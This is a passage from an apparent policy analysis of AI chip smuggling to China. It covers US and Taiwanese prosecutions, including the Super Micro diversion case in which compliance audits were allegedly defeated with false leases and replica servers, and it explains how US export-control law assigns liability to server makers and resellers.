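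Nothing in the court documents suggests that Lenovo took part. The company calls the transaction "a standard U.S. domestic sale" to a customer who lied about its identity and plans. But *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that the US attorney in Houston described Hao Global as "a shell company that had virtually no assets or resources". A seller could have noticed, before shipping anything, that such a business was placing orders for tens of millions of dollars. Grunewald told The Wire China that Nvidia would not be to blame if a server builder failed to check its buyers, and asked whether Lenovo should have done more.

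In the Florida case, the alleged supplier was one of the accused. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes Janford Realtor, owned by Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, as a property company that never took part in a property deal. Prosecutors say it bought Nvidia processors from Brian Raymond's electronics company. Raymond's LinkedIn profile lists Bitworks as his company, according to Fortune (2025). If the allegations are true, stricter customer checks at Raymond's company would not have helped, because he already knew where the chips were going. HPE built ten of the machines that agents stopped, but prosecutors do not allege that HPE sold them to Janford.

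The case against Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang appears to be the one in which a California front company bought 205 H100s. Prosecutors say in the Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* that the pair exported chips worth tens of millions of dollars. Their company, ALX Solutions, allegedly sent at least 20 shipments intended for China, including one with a false label, according to PC Gamer. Epoch attributes about 1,600 chips to ALX, so the 205 were probably part of a larger trade.

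The most recent case is against Greg Lui, who owns EarthMade Computer, a seller of servers and other equipment near Los Angeles. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced his arrest on 1 October. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports allegations that two shipping companies in Malaysia paid EarthMade more than $176 million between January and October 2024. In one alleged transaction, Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and had them sent to Kuala Lumpur. Another member of the alleged conspiracy later told an official in Malaysia that the machines had gone on to a buyer in China.

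In all five cases, the plans involved false papers or labels. In four of them, the goods were to pass through Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, handled by people who claimed to have lawful customers. The Houston ring also used Singapore, but later turned to Canada. According to EconoTimes, the Commerce Department announced in November 2026 that exports of advanced chips to these three countries, Indonesia and Brazil would need a licence unless the buyer had its headquarters in the United States. The requirement should give BIS a chance to examine some of these shipments, but it would not have required Lenovo to get a licence to sell to a Texas company that claimed to have an American user.

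### Cases and purchase records from Asia

Singapore has brought a fraud case over servers that went to Malaysia. The accused allegedly misled the suppliers about who would use the servers, which makes the suppliers the victims. Two entries in Epoch's list, one for $250 million (Aperia) and one for $140 million (Li Ming), appear to come from this case. Together they represent about 15,600 chips, far more than reached China through Hao Global. If the charges are accurate, the servers became hard to trace only after the original buyers no longer had them.

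In Taiwan, the accused include employees of the companies that would normally check buyers. Prosecutors in Keelung charged nine people in August 2026 over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 processors, and allege that 74 of the servers entered China. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that Super Micro employees are among the nine and that prosecutors describe a senior Nvidia manager as the "central figure". The case is the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee over illegal exports. If prosecutors prove the charges, it will be a reason not to rely on a company's own sales staff to question buyers.

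C4ADS reviewed Chinese government procurement documents from July 2025 to January 2026 and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, about $30,000 each. The chips were often a small part of a much larger contract. Many of the suppliers were regional Chinese resellers that Nvidia had not authorised. In one example from C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, awarded a contract for four A100s to a supplier that belonged to the state-linked technology group Tsinghua Unigroup and was not an authorised Nvidia distributor.

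C4ADS also used trade data to find 50 shipments of restricted processors, worth about $13.4 million, that went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Together, its two totals are less than 1% of the alleged value of the Super Micro case. C4ADS believes the totals almost certainly understate the trade because it counted only chips named in the documents. The contracts are better evidence of who uses smuggled chips than of how the chips arrived. Some A100s could have entered China before the controls began in 2022, and a contract with a Chinese reseller does not identify the company that first passed the hardware on.

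Asia Times (2026) cites a Reuters report that four Chinese universities, two with military ties, had bought Super Micro servers containing restricted chips within the previous year. The report shows who built the servers, but not whether Super Micro could have stopped the diversion.

### What the count of cases can prove

Grunewald's May 2026 article counted six US smuggling cases, four of which involved purchases from server makers. The Lui case, which Dennis still described as the newest at the end of November, brings the total to seven. The Justice Department has not said who made Lui's servers. Kovar notes that EarthMade's website offers many Super Micro machines and one from Dell, but EarthMade could have bought them through a distributor. As of December 2026, server makers were the sellers in four of the seven cases, or five if Lui bought directly from one.

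The number of cases depends on how one groups the charges. Dennis counts four and EconoTimes five. Adding the Super Micro case to the table above gives six, but only five of these had begun when Grunewald wrote. Grunewald may have counted the Houston charges as two cases; the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025) describes Gong and Yuan as having conspired independently of Hsu. The values are also hard to add up. Dennis's total of $974 million combines the price of servers that reached China, the price of chips that smugglers only tried to export, and, for the Florida case, the payments that the accused received.

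Six cases are also too few for a precise estimate. Even if they were a random sample of all smuggling cases, finding server makers in four of them would give a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 96% for the share of cases that involve them.

Purchases from companies with offices in the United States, which include most of the large server makers, are more likely to end in a prosecution, so the prosecuted cases are not a random sample. US agents arrest people in the United States. Every individual defendant in the table lived there or was there when the case began, while one of the three people charged in the Super Micro case remains at large in Taiwan. Investigators can also demand emails, invoices and signed certificates from an American seller, but they may be unable to get any records if a smuggler buys from a small reseller in Kuala Lumpur and pays through a bank in Hong Kong.

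Limited enforcement budgets and slow investigations narrow the sample further. CyberScoop puts federal spending on enforcing export controls at $122 million for all of 2025, so investigators have reason to favour large schemes. A buyer who wants hundreds of servers is more likely to need a large server maker than one who wants a few dozen chips. David Rybicki, a lawyer whom Gerut interviewed, says most investigations take years. Lui's alleged exports took place in 2023 and 2024 but became public only in October 2026, too late for Epoch's list. At the price Lui paid for the 27 servers, $300 million would have bought more than 1,000 of them, or about 8,500 chips if each held eight.

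Good compliance can lead to prosecutions. Nvidia told Gerut that its checks had led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers. The seller that questioned Zheng's emails gave prosecutors some of their best evidence, and the case counts as one that involved a server maker, although no servers were exported. A seller that asked no questions might never have appeared in court papers.

These biases probably make server makers look more important than they are compared with resellers abroad, but they have less effect on comparisons between American sellers. Prosecutors could reach Raymond's small company as easily as Lenovo, yet smugglers who bought inside the United States seem to have gone mostly to large server makers. This modestly supports the case for supervising those companies, since buyers with false papers evidently thought they could deceive them.

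Epoch's figures are a better guide to how much hardware is at stake, because its median total includes an allowance for undetected smuggling. Epoch assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers went to China. That would be 70,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly a tenth to a fifth of the 660,000. If the allegations hold up, that share of the trade came from a single server maker's sales, and its own employees were involved.

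## The Super Micro diversion case

On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three people linked to Super Micro. They allege that the three had a front company in Southeast Asia buy about $2.5 billion of Super Micro's servers, and that many of the servers then went to China. The case is by far the largest US prosecution over smuggled AI chips by value. It also provides the most detailed public account of what happened inside a server maker after its staff began to doubt a buyer.

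### The people, the buyer and the route

Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw founded Super Micro in 1993 with Charles Liang, who still runs it, and Liang's wife, Sara Liu. When prosecutors charged Liaw, he was senior vice president of business development and sat on the board. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang worked in the Taiwan office. Prosecutors describe him as a general manager, while *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) describes him as a sales manager. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor and broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Prosecutors charged all three with conspiring to violate export controls, which carries up to 20 years in prison, and with two lesser counts of conspiring to smuggle and to defraud the United States. Super Micro is not a defendant.

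Prosecutors have not named the buyer, which they call Company-1. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and told executives at Company-1 what to order. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in Southeast Asia. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China, although nobody involved had a licence to send them there.

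Company-1 bought $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, a figure that news reports often misstate as the value of the servers the defendants smuggled. Prosecutors have valued the hardware that reached China only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they say it came to at least $510 million. They describe the overall amount as "massive quantities". If Company-1 existed mainly to pass servers on, most of the $2.5 billion probably did go to China, but Epoch AI's assumption that at least half of it did goes beyond any figure the prosecutors have published.

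The Biden administration's worldwide licensing rule, due to take effect on 13 May 2025, probably explains the timing of the $510 million. In January, Liaw allegedly wrote to an executive at Company-1, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" and a few days later promised to ship an order of 512 B200s by February. The messages appear in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China* (Gerut, 2026), which draws on the indictment.

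In the year to June 2024, Company-1 spent $99.7 million with Super Micro, which made it the eleventh-biggest buyer but accounted for less than 1% of Super Micro's $14.9 billion in sales. At least $2.4 billion of its purchases must have come in the following eighteen months. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) calculates that one in every 20 dollars Super Micro earned from 2024 to 2025 came from the front company. An account of this size deserved closer attention than most, although fast growth alone was not suspicious in this market, since Super Micro's own sales had just doubled.

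### How the orders passed Super Micro's checks

*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a close reading of the indictment, reports that Super Micro's compliance team placed holds on shipments and began audits as Company-1's orders grew. This is the most important allegation in the case for the argument about stricter duties, because it means the company's staff saw a problem before some of the servers had left and had the power to stop those shipments. They could see the orders in the company's own records, so they didn't need a tip from Nvidia or the government.

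Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang then worked to get the holds lifted. It isn't clear from accounts of the indictment who formally released the shipments or what reasons that person gave. That person could have stopped the sales by leaving the holds in place, and so could any executive senior enough to back the compliance team against Liaw.

Compliance staff also appear to have asked whether Company-1 had room for so many machines. Chang allegedly helped produce false lease agreements to show that it had enough data-centre space. Other false records named Company-1 as the end user, and the defendants used encrypted messages to agree on their answers. The reviewers were therefore being deceived by a customer with help from one of their own colleagues. They could have refused to approve the orders until a landlord or data-centre operator confirmed the leases. If no genuine lease existed, one phone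 call might have been enough to find out.

The next safeguard was an audit in late 2024. Gerut reports that Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, who worked for Super Micro, to conduct it. Chang is also said to have worked with Company-1's executives to control what the auditors could see. Management would then have had an inspection report that looked like independent evidence, although someone on the sales side had picked the inspector. The head of trade compliance could have prevented this by appointing the auditor, provided that the Taiwan office could not change the choice.

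Super Micro's directors were looking into exports at about the same time. Ernst & Young (EY), the company's financial auditor, resigned in October 2024 in the middle of its work, saying it could no longer rely on management. The board appointed a new director, Susie Giordano, to investigate, and she reviewed 11 export transactions that EY had noted. *Supermicro’s co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China* (Gerut, 2026) reports that she saw no evidence that anyone had tried to get around the controls or knew that products might be diverted. If the indictment is right, the scheme was under way while she was investigating. It is unclear whether any of the 11 transactions involved Company-1, and a sample that small could easily have missed it.

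Super Micro scheduled a more rigorous audit for August 2025. By then, prosecutors say, the real servers had gone to China, so Sun and Chang filled Company-1's warehouses with non-working replicas. Sun expected to need about 100 people, forklift operators, and a shuttle bus between the hotel and the warehouse. Super Micro's compliance worker allegedly spent the audit off site, "enjoying entertainment" at Company-1's expense. Sun told Liaw afterwards that the audit had gone smoothly and had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Liaw replied, "That's spectacular!" and placed new orders within days.

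An auditor could have become suspicious without opening a box, because Company-1 claimed to be the end user and to have leased data-centre space, yet its servers were sitting in warehouses while other buyers were competing for the same chips. Customers sometimes have to wait for a building or a power connection, so the stored boxes did not prove diversion. But they were a good reason to ask someone to plug in a few machines, which would have exposed the replicas at once. The audit came too late to stop the shipments that had already reached China, but the compliance team could have used it to block later orders.

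In December 2025 BIS sent an officer to check the same purchases. Before the visit, surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes. Sun allegedly introduced himself to the officer as "Michael" from Company-1's law firm. The US government could have halted further sales after this visit, but the visit, like Super Micro's August audit, took place after delivery. Of these checks, only the earlier holds could have kept the hardware out of China.

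### The guilty plea and the coming trial

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. AsiaOne lists four counts: the three conspiracies in the original indictment and a further conspiracy to obstruct justice. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the plea was part of a deal with prosecutors and that the court will sentence Sun in September 2027. His plea makes it hard to argue that the diversion never happened, but it does not establish what Liaw knew.

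Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April, as Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) reports. His lawyer, Guy Petrillo, told Fortune (2026) that he looks forward to "clearing his good name". The trial has been moved from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Gerut's *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (2026). The court postponed it after Liaw's lawyer disclosed in June that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena, and argued that the documents the company produced could help the defence.

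The prosecution will probably rely heavily on Liaw's messages. In March 2025 an executive at Company-1 sent him a news article about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips, with the comment "I'm very concerned Wally." Liaw allegedly tried to reassure the executive and kept asking about orders. In August a broker sent him a Justice Department announcement of more arrests, and he answered with sobbing-face emojis. If the messages are genuine and complete, they suggest he knew the business was risky. The jury will have to decide whether they also show he knew where the servers were going.

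Chang has not appeared in court, and prosecutors described him as a fugitive when they announced the charges.

### The charges in Taiwan

The Taiwanese case over 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips appears to concern separate sales, since the US indictment involves the older H100, H200 and B200. All the servers were Super Micro's, according to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026), which counts eight defendants and treats a ninth person's case as related. AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) counts all nine together, with one from Nvidia, two from Super Micro and six others.

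Of the 74 servers that allegedly reached China, 50 went through Indonesia, 16 went directly, and eight went through Japan and Hong Kong with the help of a Japanese company that some of the defendants had set up. An attempt to export the other 56 failed, and those servers are still in Taiwan.

According to prosecutors, Nvidia had to approve the sales through a strict review, and company staff had to visit any customer buying more than eight high-end servers. Some of the accused allegedly got around these checks with fake websites and false information. But prosecutors also say that the Nvidia manager, whom AP identifies only by the family name Chang (he is not the Super Micro manager in the US case), was responsible for authorising the release of the chips. They are seeking the maximum sentence of five years for him and three others.

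Having a second company approve a sale is a sensible precaution against a dishonest seller. If these charges are true, it failed here because someone at the second company was also involved. The Super Micro employees could have stopped the sales by reporting their doubts, as could the Nvidia manager by refusing to release the chips.

Nvidia told AP that it would work with the Taiwanese authorities to resolve the allegations. Super Micro said its cooperation had led to the arrests of its two former employees. Earlier in the summer, when the authorities were questioning its staff, the company had said in its *Taiwan Business Update* (2026), a letter to customers and partners, that it was not a target and had been giving investigators information for several months.

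### Super Micro's defence and its new controls

Super Micro says the three defendants in the US case deceived it. Liang (2026), in *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang*, called the company "a victim of the elaborate schemes" and said they had fooled both federal authorities and its compliance team. The indictment partly supports this. If the whole company had been part of the plan, nobody would have needed to build thousands of fake servers to pass its audit. But two of the defendants were the company's own managers, one of them a director.

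The company put Liaw and Chang on leave, ended Sun's contract and later cut all ties with them. In April two directors, Scott Angel and Tally Liu, began an investigation with the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson and the forensic accountants AlixPartners. Supermicro (2026) announced the results on 20 August. The investigators looked at the sales to Company-1 and at "a selection" of other customers for restricted products. They found no evidence that any current member of senior management knew of the alleged scheme or of any actual diversion, and did not find that the company had directly sold controlled products to known restricted parties or places.

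These findings are narrow enough that everything in the indictment could also be true. The word "current" excludes Liaw, who had resigned. The indictment also does not allege that Super Micro sold directly to a customer it knew to be restricted, since the purpose of Company-1 was to avoid such sales. Mark Newman, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, told Gerut that the company had in effect said "nothing to see here".

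As a result of the investigation, Super Micro dismissed or otherwise disciplined several people in sales, business development and technical support for breaking its policies or code of conduct. Technical support staff may learn where a server is running when a customer asks for help. But Super Micro has not said what the disciplined support staff did, so their cases may have had nothing to do with diverted machines. Nvidia told CRN (*Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*) that it gives diverted systems no service or support. It also called enforcement "rigorous and effective", which is hard to reconcile with a scheme that allegedly lasted about two years.

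DeAnna Luna, who had run trade compliance since 2024, became acting chief compliance officer. In April Supermicro announced that she would report to the general counsel, Yitai Hu, who was leading a separate review of the company's trade compliance. Hu reports to Liang. This puts Luna outside the sales organisation, but still two steps below a chief executive who is under pressure to increase revenue. The board says it has adopted all the investigation's recommendations for the compliance programme, but the announcement did not list them, so outsiders cannot tell whether a sales manager could still choose an auditor or persuade someone to lift a hold.

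US investigations have continued. The grand jury subpoena came from the Manhattan prosecutors and covers Liaw and others named in the indictment. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, has separately asked for documents about customers, including Company-1. The SEC and the Justice Department had already subpoenaed the company in late 2024, after an investor betting against its shares published a critical report. Those subpoenas had led to no charges when the company filed *Note 13. Commitments and Contingencies*, part of its accounts. BIS helped to investigate the diversion case and could seek a civil penalty from the company, as it has before.

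Shareholders have also sued. The indictment cut Super Micro's market value by a third in a day, and the *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026), filed that month, accuses the company of hiding weak export controls and illegal sales to companies based in China. Morales (2026), in *Supermicro sued by shareholders over claims Nvidia executive’s wife knew about illicit*, reports on a suit from November alleging that a former chief growth officer must have known about the sales. Neither claim has been proved. A California judge has dismissed a separate shareholder suit about accounting because its allegations were too vague, though Law360's *Super Micro Fraud Suit Dismissed Over Vague Allegations* describes the company's victory as "for now".

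### One badly run company, or a problem for all server makers?

Super Micro had broken export law before. Between September 2001 and March 2003 it sent servers and other equipment to Iran six times through a distributor in Dubai, without the required licences. Officials said at the time that its senior director of strategic sales knew of the embargo or had reason to know. The company pleaded guilty in 2006 and paid about $455,000 in all: a $150,000 criminal fine, $125,400 to BIS and $179,327 to the Treasury. None of the founders faced charges. Gerut points out that the China allegations follow the same pattern, in which the goods go to a country where the sale is legal and someone hides the real buyer.

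The company created an export control programme in response to the Iran case, so it had about twenty years' experience of running one when it began selling AI servers. It also had repeated trouble with its accounts. Nasdaq suspended its shares in 2018, and in 2020 the company paid $17.5 million to settle with the SEC. Liaw left during the accounting scandal, but the company took him back as an adviser in 2021 and returned him to the board in December 2023. Prosecutors say the diversion scheme had begun about two months before he rejoined the board.

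The board's review after EY's resignation covered export compliance and the rehiring of former employees, among other things, according to the National Law Review. It concluded that there had been no fraud or misconduct by senior management. It also recommended replacing the chief financial officer, David Weigand, immediately, but he was still in the job 20 months later. This record makes Super Micro look unusually slow to act on warnings. Liaw's position was also unusual. Brian Burke, a litigator whom Gerut interviewed, noted that Liaw was a founder, a senior manager and a director. A compliance officer who wanted to keep a hold in place against Liaw's wishes would have needed a lot of confidence in the chief executive's support.

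Much of what allegedly went wrong at Super Micro could happen at any server maker. Lenovo's compliance team also believed a false story about an end user, and nobody has accused a Lenovo employee of helping to tell it. David Rybicki, the defence lawyer, told Gerut that Super Micro had serious compliance failures, but that the scheme was also "pretty sophisticated". The people who staged the replicas thought they could fool both a company auditor and a federal officer.

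The commercial pressure is also common to the industry. Super Micro's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods, ranged from about 11% to 15.5% in 2024. If its sales to Company-1 earned similar margins, they brought in between $280 million and $390 million of gross profit, several hundred times what the company had paid over Iran. Any rival offered the same business would have had a strong reason to accept the customer's explanations. Super Micro describes diversion as an "industry-wide challenge", which may be accurate even though it suits the company to say so.

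The evidence partly supports each explanation. False leases and replica servers could deceive a well-run company, and every server maker employs people whose job is to sell. Super Micro seems distinctive in that its staff did become suspicious and a founder was allegedly in a position to deflect their suspicions. The Taiwanese charges suggest that Liaw was not the whole problem, because they involve managers with much less power, at two companies. But those sales also involved Super Micro's machines and employees, so they reveal little about Dell or HPE, whose internal records have not yet been exposed by a prosecution.

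Liaw's trial may clarify which explanation matters more. If the evidence shows that compliance staff objected and someone outside their department released the shipments anyway, the main fault was how Super Micro distributed authority. If the staff released the shipments themselves because the leases looked genuine, any server maker that relies on its customers' documents could make the same mistake.

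## What the law requires a seller to know

A server maker deceived by forged leases into shipping to a front company has not necessarily broken the law. When a customer diverts the goods, the seller is generally liable only if it had "knowledge" that this would happen. The EAR define "knowledge" more broadly than everyday English does, but a seller who was honestly deceived, or who didn't ask many questions, can still fall outside the definition.

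### Knowledge and the duty to inquire

Under part 772 of the EAR, people know of a circumstance if they are certain or nearly certain of it, or if they have "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". The regulations do not say how high the probability must be. BIS can infer this awareness from evidence that someone consciously disregarded facts they knew or wilfully avoided learning the facts. The definition also covers variants such as "reason to know", which appear elsewhere in the regulations.

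The definition matters largely because of a rule called General Prohibition Ten, which bars anyone from going ahead with a transaction while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. The rule covers selling, buying, financing, storing, transporting and servicing the goods, so it applies even to a sale inside the United States, which is not an export. Lenovo called its sale to Hao Global domestic, but that would have been no defence if its staff had known the boards were going to Shenzhen.

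BIS's general know-your-customer guidance, a supplement to the EAR, lets an exporter accept what a customer says unless a red flag appears or some other rule requires a check. As Avellar and Grunewald explain, a red flag triggers a duty to inquire. The seller must then find out enough about the user, the use and the destination to explain the red flag. If the seller can explain it, the sale can go ahead. Otherwise the seller should hold the shipment, or give BIS the facts and apply for a licence.

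Another signed promise from the buyer will rarely be enough. The law firm Morgan Lewis's briefing *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) cites recent enforcement actions in which buyers' certifications did not outweigh other signs that the certifications were false.

BIS also forbids companies to "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to keep customers from mentioning where the goods will end up. It regards such a policy as a reason for a heavier penalty. BIS can also attribute an employee's knowledge to the employer. This could matter for Super Micro, which says its own people deceived it. If prosecutors prove that Liaw and Chang knew where the servers were going, BIS could argue in a civil case that the company knew too.

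### Eleven warning signs

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), published on 13 May 2025, lists eleven red flags for AI chips and the servers that contain them:

- The customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began.
- The customer received some before then, but far more afterwards.
- The customer gives only a home address, for more chips than one person could use.
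- The customer has little or no presence online, or its English website differs suspiciously from the version in another language.
- Nobody will say where the goods will be installed, or where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters.
- The goods are going to a business, such as a freight forwarder or mail centre, that would not normally need them.
- The customer shares an address with a company on a US restricted list, or has a very similar one.
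- The supposed user's address is only a law office, a virtual office or a shipping company.
- The buyer's address is in a country for which the chips need a licence.
- The data centre cannot confirm that it has enough power, cooling and space.
- A cloud company cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

Some of these signs are much more useful than others. The first two cover a large part of the AI industry, including most neoclouds, because demand has grown so much since 2022. The fifth, read literally, covers any sale to a distributor that buys for stock and does not yet know who will want the servers. BIS probably does not mean to stop all such sales, since in the same document it suggests asking customers whether they are buying for stock and how likely they are to re-export. But a server maker could reasonably be unsure how much it must find out about its distributor's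 customers.

The sign about power, cooling and space is more specific, and a seller can check it. Super Micro's compliance staff appear to have tried to do so with Company-1. The sixth sign fits Janford Realtor, the property company in the Florida case.

The document recommends that sellers check when a customer was incorporated and who owns it, and obtain an end-user certificate and a written attestation from the data centre. It describes site visits as "best practice". These steps are advice, and skipping one does not in itself break the law, but a seller that noticed one of the eleven signs would now find it hard to argue that it saw nothing suspicious. The list came too late to affect several of the known cases, including that of Hsu, who had bought his first boards from Lenovo seven months earlier.

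### Civil and criminal liability

If a seller exports something without a required licence, BIS can impose a civil penalty without proving that the seller knew it needed one. A federal appeals court accepted this strict liability in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), a case under an earlier export law. BIS does have to prove knowledge when it wants to penalise a company for what someone else did with the goods, but it only has to show that the company more likely than not had that knowledge.

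Prosecutors in a criminal case have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant acted wilfully. Courts generally take this to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, though not necessarily which regulation it broke. Deliberate ignorance can count as knowing the facts, but in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that this requires a defendant to believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A salesperson who was only careless or reckless would not meet that test. Liaw's alleged reactions to news of other people's arrests could be important at his trial partly because they bear on whether he knew that such sales were crimes.

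The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 sets the maximum penalties for each violation:

| | Civil | Criminal |
|---|---|---|
| What the government must prove | For the seller's own unlicensed export, only that it happened; for someone else's diversion, usually knowledge | A wilful violation |
| Maximum fine | Twice the value of the transaction, or $300,000 adjusted for inflation (about $374,000 in 2025), whichever is greater | $1 million |
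| Prison | None | Up to 20 years for an individual |

BIS can also take away a company's right to export, which for a large server maker could cost far more than a fine.

Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes three recent settlements that show how BIS uses these powers. None concerned AI servers. Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, moved some assembly and testing to South Korea to avoid losing business after BIS added one of its customers to the Entity List. According to BIS, the company's compliance staff then applied the wrong legal test and decided that the finished equipment did not count as American. The company and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million, the legal maximum of twice the value of the transactions.

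According to BIS, Cadence, which sells chip-design software, had "reason to know" that one of its customers was an alias for China's National University of Defense Technology. Cadence's legal team eventually spotted the red flags and worked to end the relationship, but the company then exported to an associated organisation. BIS treated those exports as a breach of General Prohibition Ten. Cadence pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case, and its combined penalties and forfeitures totalled $140 million.

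The German manufacturer Bosch paid about $36 million over goods for Huawei, the Chinese technology company. BIS partly blamed a small compliance team that lacked the expertise to deal with a new rule. Bosch had reported itself, and the Justice Department cited this and the company's cooperation when it decided not to bring charges. A company that finds a problem therefore has some reason to report it.

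### One sale through four companies

Suppose a Californian server maker sells 20 servers, each with eight B200s, to a distributor in Japan for $8 million. The distributor sells them to a reseller in Osaka, which sells them to a company in Tokyo that says it runs a small data centre. In fact the company belongs to a firm in Shenzhen and soon ships the servers there.

The first two sales need no licence, because Japan is outside the listed country groups and neither buyer has a Chinese parent. The third sale needs a licence because it is an in-country transfer to a company with a Chinese parent. The shipment to Shenzhen also needs one, because it is a re-export.

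If the fraud was good enough that nobody saw a warning sign, the server maker and the distributor are not liable, because their own sales were lawful and they did not know about the others. The reseller is in a weaker position because its transfer needed a licence. BIS could seek a civil penalty, though it would probably be lenient with a seller that had been careful. The reseller would also have to explain how it missed the parent in Shenzhen, since not knowing where a customer's parent is based is one of the eleven red flags. The Tokyo company is liable for the shipment to China, and its efforts to hide its owner would help prosecutors prove it acted wilfully.

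If one of the server maker's engineers hears before shipment that the machines' users are in Shenzhen, the server maker then has to inquire. The distributor might provide a good explanation, such as confirmation of the order from a Japanese data centre with no Chinese owner. If the answers do not explain the users in Shenzhen and the server maker ships anyway, BIS can infer knowledge and seek a penalty of up to $16 million for that sale. If emails also show that managers understood the sale was illegal, those managers and the company could face criminal charges. The distributor keeps its defence if nobody told it what the engineer had heard.

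The warning might instead come six months after delivery, when someone in Shenzhen asks for a repair. The original sale remains lawful, because its legality depends on what the server maker knew at the time. But once the server maker knows that the machines are in China illegally, General Prohibition Ten bars it from repairing them or sending spare parts. The server maker would also have to look into the distributor's next order before filling it.

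### Foreign resellers

The Osaka reseller has to follow US law even if it has no office, staff or customers in the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, advanced chips made abroad with US technology are subject to the EAR wherever they are. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept the rule's worldwide scope for these chips when it revised the regulations in November 2026.

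Enforcing the law abroad is harder. Avellar and Grunewald explain that BIS can impose a civil penalty on a foreign company by itself, but a criminal case requires the Justice Department to indict and another government to extradite. Investigators may also need that government's help to see the company's records or enter its warehouse. A reseller with no property in the United States can ignore a fine.

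BIS can cut off a foreign company's supply of chips by putting it on the Entity List for acting against US national security interests, even if the company has not broken the EAR. This could ruin an established distributor, but the owner of a small reseller may be able to register a new company and start again.

BIS therefore depends on sellers further up the chain. In its 2025 guidance, it suggests that they have customers promise to follow the EAR and to pass the same terms on to their own customers. Such a promise might let the server maker in the example take action against its distributor, but only after somebody discovered where the servers had gone.

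### Chinese buyers abroad and licensed sales to China

The EAR have required a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China since November 2023. The Biden administration's worldwide licensing rule, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, moved this requirement to another part of the regulations. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, some sellers asked whether the requirement had lapsed too. BIS confirmed in 2026 that the requirement still applied.

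BIS answered on 31 May 2026 that it had not. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) warns exporters and resellers not to treat BIS's May 2025 announcement as a general safe harbour. BIS did say that "bona fide operators" of data centres need not stop using or servicing equipment they already had, but it did not define the term.

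Some advanced chips have become easier to sell to customers in China. Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to sell them there under a presumption of denial, which meant it would almost always refuse. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Nvidia's B200 does not because its total processing performance is about 36,000.

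To get this kind of review, the seller must certify many facts and supply data to support some of them. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and the exports must not delay any American customer's order or take up factory capacity needed for American buyers. Total shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. The buyer must be allowed to receive the chips and must check its own customers, including those who would use the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips perform as the seller described.

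A seller may ordinarily rely on the buyer's account unless something looks wrong, but here it has to establish the facts before it ships. Some of those facts are about the chip designer's business. A server maker could hardly certify anything about global factory capacity, for example, without Nvidia's help. BIS expected the change to lead to only about 100 more licence applications a year.

The policy covers only direct exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS still presumes denial for shipments from third countries and for Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. BIS might therefore grant a company in Shanghai a licence for H200s but would almost certainly refuse one to its subsidiary in Singapore. The difference makes some sense as a measure against diversion, since BIS can have the chips tested before they leave the United States and knows from the start that the customer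 is Chinese.

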